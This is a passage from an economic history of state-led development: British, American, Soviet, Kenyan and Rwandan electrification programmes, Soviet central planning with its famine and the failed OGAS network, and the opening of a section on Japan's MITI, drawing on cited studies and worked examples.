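The countryside got very little electricity. In 1926 electricity use was 252 kWh per person in Moscow and 1 kWh in rural areas. The commission had partly expected this. It noted in April 1920 that investment in farming would bring better returns from more horses and simpler machines than from electricity. Power did not reach 80% of villages until the 1960s.

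### Britain's grid

Britain in the early 1920s had hundreds of separate electricity suppliers, many with small stations and incompatible frequencies. In 1919 Parliament had appointed commissioners who could persuade suppliers to combine but could not compel them, and few suppliers did so. The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created the Central Electricity Board, a public body that built a network of 132,000-volt lines across the country.

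The Board left the power stations with the companies and councils that owned them. It selected the most efficient stations, told them when to run, bought their output and sold it back to local suppliers. Connecting stations saves money partly because machines break down at different times. Suppose ten towns each need one generator and keep another in reserve. If engineers connect the towns, two or three spare generators may be enough for all ten. The regional networks were running by the mid-1930s, and engineers began operating them as one national system in 1938.

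Seven years of failed persuasion are fairly good evidence that British suppliers would not have connected so quickly by themselves. They might have done so later, since American utilities were already linking their systems in the 1920s. British planners also took less risk on demand than GOELRO's did, because the grid's first users were suppliers that already had customers. The scheme did little for farms, since the Board left local lines to the existing suppliers. The government nationalised the industry in 1948 and privatised it in 1990, then bought back the electricity system operator in 2024.

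### Lending to American farmers

In 1930 about 85% of American households off the farm had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city and about three in the country. In 1923 the utilities' association supervised the building of lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Most private utilities did not apply, because they thought the REA's limits on prices would make the lines unprofitable. Farmers therefore set up cooperatives, which received 90% of the money, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013). Some utilities sent people to the founding meetings to raise fears about what farmers would owe if a cooperative failed, although a member risked only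 a $5 fee.

To get a loan, a group had to:

1. Map the line and draw up engineering plans.
2. Incorporate under state law and secure permission to cross people's land.
3. Find a supplier of wholesale power, ideally at about one cent per kWh.
4. Show that members' bills would repay the loan.

The REA rejected projects whose power would cost too much, since wholesale electricity made up about three-quarters of a cooperative's payments. It made 25-year loans at between 2.69% and 3% interest, when similar loans usually cost 6%. It also trained managers, checked the accounts and offered five-year loans for wiring houses.

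Its engineers arguably mattered more than its interest rate. They doubled the distance between poles and simplified the hardware, which cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850. A typical project had 250 miles of line and 800 customers, or 3.2 customers to the mile. If a mile costs C and the interest rate is r, each customer's yearly share of a 25-year loan is

(C/3.2) · r/(1 − (1 + r)^−25)

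At $2,000 a mile and 6% interest, this comes to about $49 a year. A better design that cuts the cost to $850 a mile saves $28 of that, and lending at 3% saves less than $6 more, bringing the total down to $15. Private companies might eventually have found the same savings, but they had less reason to look for them.

By 1940 REA loans had paid for more than 250,000 miles of line and connected over 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number of farms with electricity. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the subsidy was worth 18 to 26% of the loans' value when the REA made them, because private lenders would have charged more for the risk. Almost none of the feared losses occurred. In 1960 fewer than 1% of loans were more than 30 days late, so the final cost to taxpayers was low.

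Kitchens and Fishback estimated the loans' effects from changes within counties over the 1930s. They adjusted for distance to existing power lines, because the REA preferred areas near those lines, and checked that the counties that later received loans had not already been doing better in the 1920s. The loans raised crop output and output per acre, and limited the fall in land values and in the number of farms. Local businesses other than farms gained little. Some farms would have been connected without the loans, since the share with electricity had already risen from 3.2% in 1925 to 10% in 1930. But more farms gained electricity in the five years after 1935 than in the previous 53.

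### Short-run and long-run effects

Nearly every American farm had electricity by 1960. Connection dates varied widely by place, and Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, used that variation to estimate how electricity affected rural counties. Over 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and farms near a plant were cheaper to supply. Utilities chose the sites for their coal, water and access to cities. Rural customers used less than a tenth of the output, so a county's farms had little influence over whether it got a plant.

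Lewis and Severnini used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing counties as power plants opened nearer to some than to others. In the short run, farmland and houses rose in value, and more people lived and worked on farms. Local incomes and business outside farming barely changed.

Electricity could be valuable to rural households even if their incomes stayed flat. If it makes farms more productive, land prices and wages both rise. If it makes rural houses more pleasant, people will pay more to live there and accept lower wages. A large rise in property values with little change in wages suggests that both happened. Lewis and Severnini estimate that the average rural household would have given up 24% of its yearly income for electricity, and that the benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even with fewer than four farms per mile. This implies that the companies that turned farmers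 away in the 1920s underestimated what the service was worth or could not collect enough of that value in bills.

The long-run effects were broader. By 2000 the counties that got power early had 15% more people than similar counties that got it late, although everyone had been connected for decades by then. Many of the new jobs were in construction, trade and services. In remote areas, a larger farm sector supported the growth. Near big cities, suburbs spread into the electrified countryside and pushed farming out.

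The design supports the claim that early electricity caused local growth, but it does not measure how much the country gained. Part of the 15% is relocation, because a family that moved to a county that got electricity early left somewhere else.

Over a wider area, electricity also changed the kind of work people did. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, Gaggl, Gray and colleagues studied high-voltage lines between 1910 and 1940, using hydroelectric potential to isolate differences that came from geography. They attribute about half of the rise in the share of factory operatives and 18% of the fall in the share of farmers to electrification. These are effects of the technology regardless of who built the lines, so they cannot be credited to federal policy.

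### The Tennessee Valley

The TVA is a better case for judging the national gain, because its founders wanted to change the economy of a whole region. Congress created it in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and generate power along the Tennessee River. It built dams, produced fertiliser and sold cheap electricity, and by 1952 it supplied 175 counties in seven states. Its reservoirs also forced thousands of families off their land.

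Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the Tennessee Valley with regions for which politicians had proposed similar authorities that Congress never approved. The comparison is sensible because those regions had also looked like candidates for federal development. Farm employment grew faster in the valley while the subsidies lasted, but those gains then disappeared. Manufacturing employment kept growing faster for decades after the federal money had largely stopped.

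Kline and Moretti then estimated that the dams, roads and other works raised the productivity of American manufacturing by about 0.3%, and that the benefits exceeded the programme's cost. Factories also tend to be more productive near other factories, because they share suppliers and skilled workers. When the TVA drew factories into the valley, firms there gained from having more neighbours, but firms elsewhere lost neighbours. Kline and Moretti found that these two effects roughly cancelled out nationally. Their estimate of the national gain depends more on their economic model than the local results do.

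### Kenya and Rwanda

These results raised hopes that rural electricity would do the same for poor countries today. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020). They worked with Kenya's rural electrification agency in 150 communities and offered households connections at randomly chosen prices, from the standard price of about $400 down to zero.

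Nearly everyone accepted a free connection, but most refused one even at less than half the usual price. Households were willing to pay much less than it cost to connect them. The newly connected families used very little power, and in the first few years the researchers found no meaningful effect on their income, health or children's schooling. Households received their offers at random, so Kenyan officials could not have distorted the result by picking promising villages.

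A few years may be too short to judge the effects of electrification, given how long the American effects took to appear. *10 Years After* (Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 rural communities in Rwanda up to ten years after they joined the grid. The government raised the country's electrification rate from 6% in 2009 to 54% in 2023. In the connected communities, only 51% of all households had a connection. Among the households closest to the lines, which could connect for $93, 82% had one, hardly more than after three and a half years.

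The average connected Rwandan household used 8.1 kWh a month, enough to run an 11-watt bulb continuously. Lewis and Severnini based their American calculations on an average of 3,854 kWh a year, about 40 times as much. Only 23% of these Rwandan households owned an appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio, and 4.5% used one to earn money. Purchase records for 147,074 rural households elsewhere in the country also showed low use that did not grow.

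The Rwandan study has no randomised control group, so it is weaker evidence than the Kenyan experiment about the effects of electricity, but it is strong evidence that consumption did not rise over ten years. Power cuts cannot explain this result, since supply in rural Rwanda is fairly reliable.

Masselus and colleagues conclude that economic benefits do not easily justify extending the grid to such places, although fairness might. In an earlier version of the study, they add that small solar systems could supply most of the electricity these households use at lower cost. Most long-run studies in Asia and Latin America, like the American ones, have found large effects, so the doubt applies more to rural Africa than to poor countries in general.

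### What the American farms had

Low income alone does not explain the difference. Many places the REA served had incomes and roads comparable to those of developing countries today, according to Kitchens and Fishback.

American farmers, however, could borrow to buy the machines that made a connection useful. In 1934 the federal government set up the Electric Home and Farm Authority, which financed approved appliances, and the Federal Housing Administration, which backed loans for wiring and home improvements. Lewis and Severnini think this credit allowed almost every household to take full advantage of electricity. In a 1920s trial in Red Wing, Minnesota, eight farms that received free use of appliances and farm equipment consumed 50% more power than the organisers had predicted. The Kenyan experiment lowered the price of connections but not of appliances, so it did not test what such credit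 would do there.

Farmers also had products that electricity could improve and towns to sell them in. Cooled tanks kept milk from spoiling, and milking machines halved the labour of milking. A lamp in a pigpen could pay for a year's power by saving one piglet from being trampled. In the Rwandan communities, most businesses were small shops, bars and hairdressers serving their neighbours, and only 9% of tailors had an electric sewing machine. Even a free refrigerator may not help a shop much if its customers have little to spend.

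The REA also lent selectively, to people who had organised themselves, lived fairly near a source of power and could show that they would use enough of it to repay the loan. Rwanda set out to connect everyone. A programme that screens for demand will have better average results than one that aims at universal access, even if electricity has the same effect on any given household. This probably explains some of the gap in results, but not all, because farms outside the first REA projects also took up electricity by 1960.

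Finally, a Rwandan family without a connection can buy a battery torch or a small solar lamp. American farm families without one usually relied on kerosene, and fewer than 4% of farms owned a generator in 1930. Better substitutes make the first few kilowatt-hours from the grid less valuable, and those make up most of what rural Rwandans use.

### Who paid for wrong guesses

The REA has the strongest record of the four programmes. It quickly achieved its aim in places that private companies had refused to serve, and its borrowers repaid their loans. A cooperative that overestimated demand would have had to answer to its members and to a lender that inspected its books. In the Soviet Union, planners who overestimated what they could build kept their funding, while town utilities and villages went without. The party later purged several of the engineers who had drawn up the plan, removing people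 who could have corrected it.

American public bodies could also misjudge demand. In the 1960s and 1970s, the TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors because it expected electricity use to keep growing fast. When growth slowed, it cancelled eight of them in the early 1980s, after spending billions of dollars. Collingridge had described this error in electricity planning. The TVA was able to stop building, but its customers had to pay for the unfinished plants.

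Congress found it harder to end a programme that had succeeded. Cooperatives formed to serve farms kept receiving federal subsidies as their territory filled with houses. Many of the newer customers of one cooperative near Indianapolis lived in suburban subdivisions, according to a 1984 newspaper report that Lewis and Severnini quote in an early draft of their study. Congress abolished the REA in 1994, more than thirty years after almost every farm had electricity, and passed its lending to a new agency, the Rural Utilities Service. By 2013 cooperatives served 42 million people and maintained 42% of the country's distribution lines.

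## Soviet central planning, 1928 to 1991

In 1928 the Soviet government folded the GOELRO electrification plan into a five-year plan for the whole economy. Its leaders aimed to overtake the advanced capitalist countries in industrial output per head as quickly as possible. By the mid-1930s the state owned nearly all industry and trade, had forced most peasants onto collective farms and issued output orders to factories across the country. The leaders had no blueprint for this system, which Gregory describes in *The Dictator's Orders* as a product of trial and error.

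### Material balances

Planners at Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, started with the output the party wanted and worked back to the inputs it would need. For each important good they drew up a material balance, a table in which the good's total sources had to equal its total uses. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), the sources were domestic production, imports and stocks, and the uses were factory inputs, investment, consumption, exports and additions to stocks. Each figure then became an order to particular enterprises, so steelworks received their instructions from the steel balance.

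Take an invented economy with three goods. A tonne of steel needs 2 tonnes of coal, a tonne of coal needs 0.1 tonnes of steel for rails and pit props, and a machine needs 5 tonnes of steel. The plan for one quarter is:

| Good | Output | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 300 tonnes | Steelworks 200, heating 100 |
| Steel | 100 tonnes | Mines 30, machine works 50, building 20 |
| Machines | 10 | New factories 10 |

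Everything balances. Then the mines miss their target by 10% and deliver 270 tonnes:

1. Officials protect heating, so the steelworks get 170 tonnes of coal instead of 200.
2. The steelworks make 85 tonnes of steel instead of 100.
3. The mines and building sites keep their full 50 tonnes, which leaves 35 for the machine works.
4. The machine works build 7 machines instead of 10.

A 10% shortfall in coal has become a 15% shortfall in steel and a 30% shortfall in machines, and the new factories that need those machines will miss their own targets next. Sharing the shortage equally does not stop it from spreading. If every steel user takes a 15% cut, the mines get 25.5 tonnes, enough to produce only 255 tonnes of coal in the following quarter. Heating uses 100 tonnes of that, leaving the steelworks 155 tonnes, enough to make 77.5 tonnes of steel.

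A higher target spreads through the plan in the same way. An eleventh machine needs 5 tonnes of steel, which needs 10 tonnes of coal, which needs another tonne of steel, and so on. Each round is a fifth the size of the one before, so the machine takes 5/(1 − 0.2) = 6.25 tonnes of steel in total. This sum is easy with three goods, but planners had thousands of goods and no computers. They had to stop after the first few rounds, so the plans they signed already contained some shortages.

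In practice, the planners balanced supply and demand for very few goods. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians found in Stalin's archives after 1991. Gosplan's fullest balances in the early 1930s covered thirty raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery. Stalin disliked balances because they limited what he could demand, and he purged Gosplan's specialists in 1929. Factories usually received a few output assignments halfway through the plan period, and almost any superior could change them. Historians have found only one final annual plan in the ministries' files, for light industry in 1939. When coal failed to arrive, officials bargained over who would go without, and many of the disputes went up to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. One of its meetings in March 1932 had 171 agenda items.

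The Politburo steered mainly through investment. Gregory and Harrison found that it consistently set three figures: the investment budget, the amount of grain to collect from peasants and the use of foreign currency. Most of the investment went to heavy industry, and the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman had supplied the theory for this. Suppose the industries that make machinery and materials produce v roubles of new equipment a year for each rouble of their own capital, and keep a share e of it for themselves. Ignoring wear, their capital then grows at a rate of

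e × v

In Feldman's model, the output of machines and other producer goods grows each year by v times e, where v is the annual output per unit of capital in that sector and e is the share of producer goods reinvested in it. If v is 0.5 and e is 0.07, output grows by 3.5% a year, or about 46% in eleven years. If e is 0.23, output grows by 11.5% a year and more than triples in the same period. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that the Soviet share rose from 0.07 in the 1920s to 0.23 in the mid-1930s. In the model, consumers get less cloth and fewer shoes at first, but more of both later because the stock of machines is larger.

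### Steel, towns and famine

Official Soviet statistics show how lopsided the growth was:

| | 1928 | 1932 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, million tonnes | 4.3 | 5.9 | 17.7 |
| Machine tools, thousands | 2.0 | 19.7 | 48.5 |
| Wage and salary earners, millions | about 11 | about 23 | about 27 |

Steel output fell far short of the first plan's target of about 10 million tonnes and reached it only under the second, when the new works came into use. Employment exceeded the plan because managers who could not get machines hired people instead. Physical counts like these are harder to inflate than totals in roubles, but they ignored quality, so a lathe that broke in a month counted the same as one that lasted ten years. Gregory and Harrison cite Western estimates that total output doubled between 1928 and 1937 while investment quadrupled.

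Private consumption also rose, by about a quarter per head over the decade, according to Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, which summarizes his 2003 book. Most earlier scholars thought it had fallen. Real wages in most urban jobs did fall, but Allen argues that migration raised average consumption anyway. A peasant who took a factory job ate and bought more than before, even though factory wages were worth less than in 1928.

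The state paid for much of the investment by taking grain. From 1927 Stalin imposed delivery quotas at low prices, and from 1929 he forced peasants into collective farms. The campaign against "kulaks", the more prosperous peasants, affected five to six million people, according to *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014). The police exiled many of the most capable farmers and shot others. Peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, which left the farms short of draught animals. Harvests collapsed, but officials kept collecting grain, and famine followed in 1932 and 1933.

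*The Years of Hunger* (2004), by R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, estimates 5.5 to 6.5 million famine deaths. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality* (2021), by Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, cites later estimates as high as 10.8 million. Demographers led by Omelian Rudnytskyi estimate 3.9 million deaths in Ukraine alone. The estimates vary widely because registrars in the worst districts stopped recording deaths, so researchers have to infer them from censuses.

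Policy turned a bad harvest into mass death. Allen calculates that the country had 2,022 calories per person per day in 1932, almost the same as in 1929, when there was no famine, and concludes that the distribution of food was to blame. The government exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain in 1932, partly to pay for foreign machinery. That would have fed more than 8 million people for a year at a bare ration of 200 kg each. Most regional party secretaries fought for lower grain quotas, but Gregory and Harrison report that Ukraine's did not. Markevich and his co-authors found that death rates rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population, inside and outside the Ukrainian republic, which suggests that Ukrainians faced discrimination in addition to the demands of the plan.

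Planners also used prison labour through the Gulag, whose camps and colonies held about 1.7 million people by 1939. Prisoners dug the White Sea Canal in under two years, largely with hand tools, and thousands died. The canal opened on time in 1933 but was too shallow for most seagoing ships.

Stalin did retreat after the famine. He cut the quotas, let peasants keep small plots and some livestock, and legalised markets where they could sell their surplus, but he kept the collective farms. Rationing ended in 1935.

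### Was Stalin needed?

Economists disagree about how much of the growth would have happened without Stalin. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Allen argues that planned industrialisation made the Soviet Union one of the most successful developing countries of the century, second only to Japan. He built a fifty-equation model of the economy and ran it from 1928 to 1939 under different policies. The table shows the simulated GDP for 1939 in billions of 1937 roubles. Actual GDP was 200.9 in 1928 and 344.9 in 1939.

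| Institutions | Low investment in heavy industry (e = 0.07) | High investment (e = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hire only workers who cover their wage | 240.6 | 290.3 |
| Firms hire to meet output targets; peasants sell freely | 284.8 | 348.3 |
| Firms hire to meet output targets; collective farms | 270.1 | 364.6 |

Moving investment into heavy industry adds 21% to GDP in the first row. Replacing profit with output targets adds another 20%, because villages had far more people than the land needed. A private firm would not hire a former peasant who produced less than the wage, but a Soviet manager with a target to meet would, and even a little factory output was more than the village lost when the peasant left. Collectivisation adds only 5%. The model overshoots actual GDP by nearly 6%, so its error is as large as the gain from collectivisation.

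Under the New Economic Policy (NEP), which Lenin introduced in 1921 and Stalin ended, peasants could generally sell their produce freely, as in the second row. So by Allen's figures, the Soviet Union could have grown almost as fast without the collective farms and the famine.

In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) instead measure the obstacles to moving from farms to factories. Without obstacles, people would move until one more worker would add the same value in either place. They treat any remaining gap as a "wedge", a kind of hidden tax on moving, and calculate it from wages, prices and output. They then compare Stalin's economy with one in which the average wedges of tsarist Russia between 1885 and 1913 continued.

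By one estimate, Stalin's policies reduced people's welfare by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption from 1928 to 1940. The generation born in 1940 gained 16.5% over a lifetime, because by then labour and capital could move into industry more easily. For a consumer in 1928 looking ahead indefinitely, the early loss and later gains nearly cancel out, leaving a net loss of 1%. The early loss came mainly from total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), which fell by 19% in farming and 33% elsewhere in the first years of the plans, at a time when new workers were untrained and the police were arresting engineers.

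These numbers are weaker evidence against Stalin than they might seem. In a footnote, Cheremukhin and colleagues attribute 14 points of the 24% to the small capital stock Stalin inherited in 1928, after war and revolution. But they leave out repression, and their use of an average consumer hides the peasants who starved, so in that respect the true harm was greater.

The dispute is largely about which country Russia resembled. Allen thinks that without a revolution it would have stagnated like other wheat exporters when world prices collapsed between the wars, and that Japan's success was unique. Cheremukhin and colleagues reply that Russia and Japan had similar incomes and growth before the First World War. If Russia had matched Japan's record, a Russian born in 1928 would have been about 31% better off. In their 2014 paper, they attribute tsarist backwardness mostly to monopolies and barriers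 to new firms. In a simulation that removes these and changes nothing else, industry produces at least a third more than it did under Stalin.

Cheremukhin and colleagues also modelled an economy in which the NEP continued. It did about as well as Stalin's economy if productivity grew at the tsarist rate, and gave a 20% gain if it grew at Japan's. Their model is very different from Allen's, so the agreement between the two is fairly good evidence that collectivisation was unnecessary for growth, though both rely on much of Allen's data, which weakens it. Neither model tests whether the party would have accepted richer peasants and independent traders for another decade.

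### Why copying was easier than improving

The first plans aimed to catch up with industry abroad. American engineers drew up the first designs for the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, modelling it on the one in Gary, Indiana, and Ford helped to equip the car plant at Gorky. The planners already knew that a blast furnace of a given size would work. They needed money, sites and people, and the state could command all three.

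Improving on a technology was harder, partly because managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets and often got none for reaching 98%. If new equipment stopped production for a month and then raised output by 20%, the manager would miss this year's target, and the ministry would raise next year's by 20%. It was safer to keep the old machines running and ask for more materials and workers than the factory needed. Targets in tonnes also rewarded weight, and Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible.

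Managers were not bound by their budgets either. The Hungarian economist János Kornai named this problem the soft budget constraint in 1980. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses, through a subsidy, a loan that nobody collects or a higher price, has little reason to cut costs or stop a bad project. It also takes as many inputs as it can get, which makes shortages permanent. The archives show that the problem began with Stalin's industrial drive, when he could not bring himself to let important factories run out of money. Allen counts soft budgets as a benefit in the 1930s, when they put idle people to work. Once few people were idle, soft budgets mostly wasted labour and materials that could have been used elsewhere.

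The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge never reaches a planner because it concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle, which lorry is returning half empty, or which supplier is reliable. Prices reflect such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why. Soviet officials could learn of a shortage only from reports written by people who had reasons to lie.

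Hayek also predicted that a planned economy could not bind itself to general rules, and Gregory and Harrison conclude from the archives that he was right. At a meeting in 1946 the minister for aviation said it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times.

Soviet scientists invented a good deal, but the country had difficulty spreading inventions from one factory to the next. Continuous casting, in which molten steel hardens into slabs without first going into ingot moulds, saves energy and metal. Soviet engineers were among its pioneers in the 1950s, yet in the mid-1980s the Soviet Union still cast less than a fifth of its steel this way, while Japan cast about nine-tenths. A Japanese steelmaker that ignored the process would have lost customers to one that used it, whereas Soviet steelworks did not have to compete for customers.

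### The network that never got built

Computers seemed to offer a way to solve the thousands of balances that planners could not solve by hand. Graham (2017), reviewing the historian Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes the hope that linked computers could do what officials in Moscow could not. That hope has returned with AI.

The main advocate was Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. He designed a national network between 1962 and 1964 at the request of Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964. The design grew into OGAS, the All-State Automated System, with a main centre in Moscow and up to 200 regional and 20,000 local centres. Computers would work out the balances in advance, but decisions would still follow state plans, according to an essay by Peters published in summary by CIRSD, a foreign-policy institute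 in Belgrade. Glushkov also proposed replacing cash with electronic payments, which would have made much of the black market visible to the state.

The arithmetic was demanding but not hopeless. Solving the balances for n goods simultaneously by the ordinary method takes about 2n³/3 operations. For 10,000 goods that is 670 billion operations, or about eight days on the BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the late 1960s, which did a million operations a second. For a million goods it would take about 21,000 years. But most products need only a few inputs, so a good programmer can skip nearly all of those operations.

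Computers were harder to get. The Soviet Union had 5,500 in January 1970, compared with 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), and its factories built only about 350 BESM-6 mainframes in twenty years.

The Politburo considered the network on 1 October 1970, with Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it because it would have given a rival agency control over information that his ministry used. According to another review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, on Danny Reviews, the meeting "neither fully rejected nor approved" the plan. Ministries received permission to build their own computer systems, and they built them to suit themselves.

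Glushkov described what this meant in recordings he made in hospital days before he died, published as *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*. The government ordered 600 factory systems in nine ministries to follow a single standard, which his institute had developed at a radio plant in Kuntsevo. He said only one ministry did so, while others put the standard's name on their existing systems. He was proud and held grudges, but his account fits what Gregory and Harrison found about the 1930s, when ministries hid their factories' plans from Gosplan.

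He also recalled proposing that designers build computer packages for particular kinds of work, such as printing or banking. Gosplan refused because the Americans had no such concept. So he suggested the idea to a Swedish firm, which adopted the term, and he sent Gosplan the firm's printed material. Officials then hurried to catch up with Sweden. After decades of copying, the planners had no way of their own to judge an idea that nobody abroad had tried.

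OGAS probably would not have repaired the economy even with full funding, because a manager who understated capacity on paper could do the same at a terminal. Computers did well in Soviet industry where the data came from instruments rather than from people with a reason to misreport it. Around 1960, Glushkov's team connected sensors on a steel converter in Dneprodzerzhinsk to a computer in Kyiv, which advised the operator when to stop the blast. Output rose by at least 10%.

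### War, weapons and space

Defenders of planning start with the Second World War. In 1942, after losing much of its industrial territory, the Soviet Union still built more than twice as many tanks as Germany. Harrison, in a study of the defence industry, notes that it kept supplying modern weapons in worse conditions than those in which the richer economies of Italy, Japan and Germany collapsed. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* calls the Magnitogorsk works, which lay beyond the reach of the German army, "a priceless asset".

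The Soviet war effort against Germany is the best argument that the plans had value GDP does not measure. A market economy in the 1930s would probably have built fewer steelworks in the Urals and fewer tank factories. American supplies also helped the war effort. The argument does not justify collectivisation, which added little to growth and led to the loss of many farm horses.

Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into orbit in 1961, which shows that the state could direct the development of new technology as well as copy it. The rocket programmes worked under unusual conditions. Defence orders had priority, so rocket factories did not wait for steel. Army inspectors worked in the plants and could reject poor work, a power that Soviet consumers lacked. Several design bureaus competed, and officials could compare Soviet missiles with American ones, a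 standard they could not falsify.

The same engineers did worse without a settled direction. Rival designers pursued separate Moon projects, the government chose between them late, and the giant N1 rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972.

### The slowdown after 1970

Growth was weakening by 1970, and output per head had stopped rising by 1985. Allen's explanation begins with the end of surplus labour. The state kept building factories without enough workers to staff them, and the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 4.9% in 1970 and 12.2% in 1985.

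How much this matters depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 is common in rich countries, and the economist Martin Weitzman estimated 0.4 for the Soviet Union. Suppose capital starts with a third of the weight in production, and the workforce stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, each doubling of capital raises output by 26%. With an elasticity of 0.4, the first doubling raises it by about 18% and the second by only 7%. With an elasticity that low, a strategy of saving and building works well for decades and then almost stops working.

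Allen blames planners' investment decisions rather than any inherent inflexibility in Soviet machines. From the 1960s they refitted old factories instead of closing them, and moved oil and mining investment to Siberia at huge expense. Both raised the capital stock without raising output much. Weapons research also drew scientists away from civilian industry. Slower productivity growth accounts for half of the fall in growth per head, so he treats that as the most the arms race could explain.

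Many other economists think the system decayed because incentives led managers to evade their orders. Allen holds that managers carried out the plans and that the plans were foolish. Archival evidence, though mostly from Stalin's time, makes it hard to believe that managers were so obedient. But the two accounts are compatible, because leaders who receive false reports will make foolish plans.

Officials tried to decentralise planning as early as 1932, with a reform much like those that followed Stalin's death, but it soon failed. Kosygin's reform of 1965, which gave managers more say and a stake in profits, faded within a few years. Each reform threatened the officials who had to carry it out. Mikhail Gorbachev loosened central control after 1985 without freeing most prices, which left factories with neither reliable orders nor a working market. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991,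 and Russia freed most prices the following month.

The planners never reached their declared aim. According to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, Soviet income per head never rose much above a third of the American level. The planners did build an industrial and military power in about a decade, but according to the best available estimates, most of that growth would have been possible without the collective farms. Most of the suffering fell on peasants, millions of whom died.

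Other governments copied the Soviet model before its results were clear. According to Cheremukhin and colleagues, it shaped India's early five-year plans and inspired Mao's Great Leap Forward, which ended in a famine far larger than Stalin's. China still writes five-year plans, the latest for 2026 to 2030, but it has left most prices to the market since the 1990s.

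## Japan's industrial policy, 1949 to 1992

Unlike Soviet ministries, which owned the factories they directed, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), founded in 1949, dealt with private firms that could refuse. It wanted them to catch up with Western industry, and they did. According to Okazaki, in *Industrial Policy in Japan*, Japanese income per head halved in 1945, then grew by 7.6% a year until 1973 and had almost reached the American level by the 1980s. Economists still disagree about how much of this growth MITI caused.

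The first postwar policy resembled Soviet practice. In 1947 and 1948 the government gave coal and steel priority in the rationing of materials, and a state bank lent both industries money from the central bank. Steel output rose, but textile output fell and inflation accelerated. In 1949 Joseph Dodge, an American banker advising the occupation authorities, made the government balance its budget, fix the yen at 360 to the dollar and abolish most controls on prices and distribution. MITI then had to find ways to influence firms in a market economy.

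### The ministry's tools

| Tool | How officials used it | Main years |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-exchange budget | Chose which firms could import which goods | 1949 to early 1960s |
| Technology licences | Chose which firms could buy foreign know-how | 1950 to 1968 |
| Japan Development Bank (JDB) | Lent money, much of it from post office savings, at low interest | From 1951 |
| Tax relief | Cut the tax of firms that bought approved equipment | From 1952 |
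| Cartels | Let firms agree on output or capacity despite antitrust law | 1950s to 1980s |
| Administrative guidance | Gave informal advice, backed by the other tools | Mainly the 1960s |

The foreign-exchange budget was the most powerful of these in the 1950s. The government held all the country's foreign currency and allocated 70 to 80% of its import budget good by good and firm by firm. If a bale of cotton costs 100 yen abroad but 130 yen in Japan because imports are scarce, permission to import one bale is worth 30 yen. A mill that gets one permit for every bale's worth of cloth it exports can then lose up to 30 yen per bale on those exports without being worse off. MITI linked permits to exports in this way, and also to purchases of new equipment. The subsidy cost the treasury nothing, because Japanese buyers paid for it in higher prices.

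A firm that wanted to buy foreign technology on a contract lasting more than a year had to apply for a licence. According to Kiyota and Okazaki (2005), *Foreign Technology Acquisition Policy and Firm Performance in Japan, 1957-1970*, the application went through the Bank of Japan to MITI, which consulted the bureaus in charge of the applicant's industry and its main customers. The finance ministry and the Bank of Japan formed their own views, and a council decided. Officials asked unsuccessful applicants to withdraw, so formal refusals were rare. Until 1961 a firm had to show that the technology was desirable for the Japanese economy. After that, officials could refuse a licence only if they found that the technology would do harm. From 1968 the Bank of Japan approved nearly everything outside seven sensitive fields, including computers and aircraft.

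MITI's guidance had no legal force, but the ministry could punish companies that refused to follow it. When the steelmaker Sumitomo Metals rejected the ministry's production cuts in 1965, MITI threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal.

Some of these controls had the opposite of their intended effect. Hatase and Matsubayashi (2016), in *Does government promote or hinder capital accumulation?*, matched records of policy decisions to the accounts of individual firms from 1964. Measures to encourage investment sped it up in steel, chemicals and textiles, but measures to restrain it had weak effects, and firms in some industries responded by investing more. This happened when MITI shared out permission to build according to each firm's current output or capacity, which gave firms good reason to build as much as they could before the next round.

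### Johnson's thesis and the statistical evidence

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the best-known case for the ministry in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He described Japan as a "developmental state", whose first priority was economic growth. A small, highly able bureaucracy chose which industries to develop, politicians gave it room to act, and MITI coordinated the work. Johnson stressed that officials worked through private firms and competition instead of replacing them, which distinguishes his model from Soviet planning. Many foreign governments were already interested in Japan's approach. The OECD, the organisation of rich market economies, had praised MITI's guidance in 1972, and South Korea's planners borrowed heavily from Japan.

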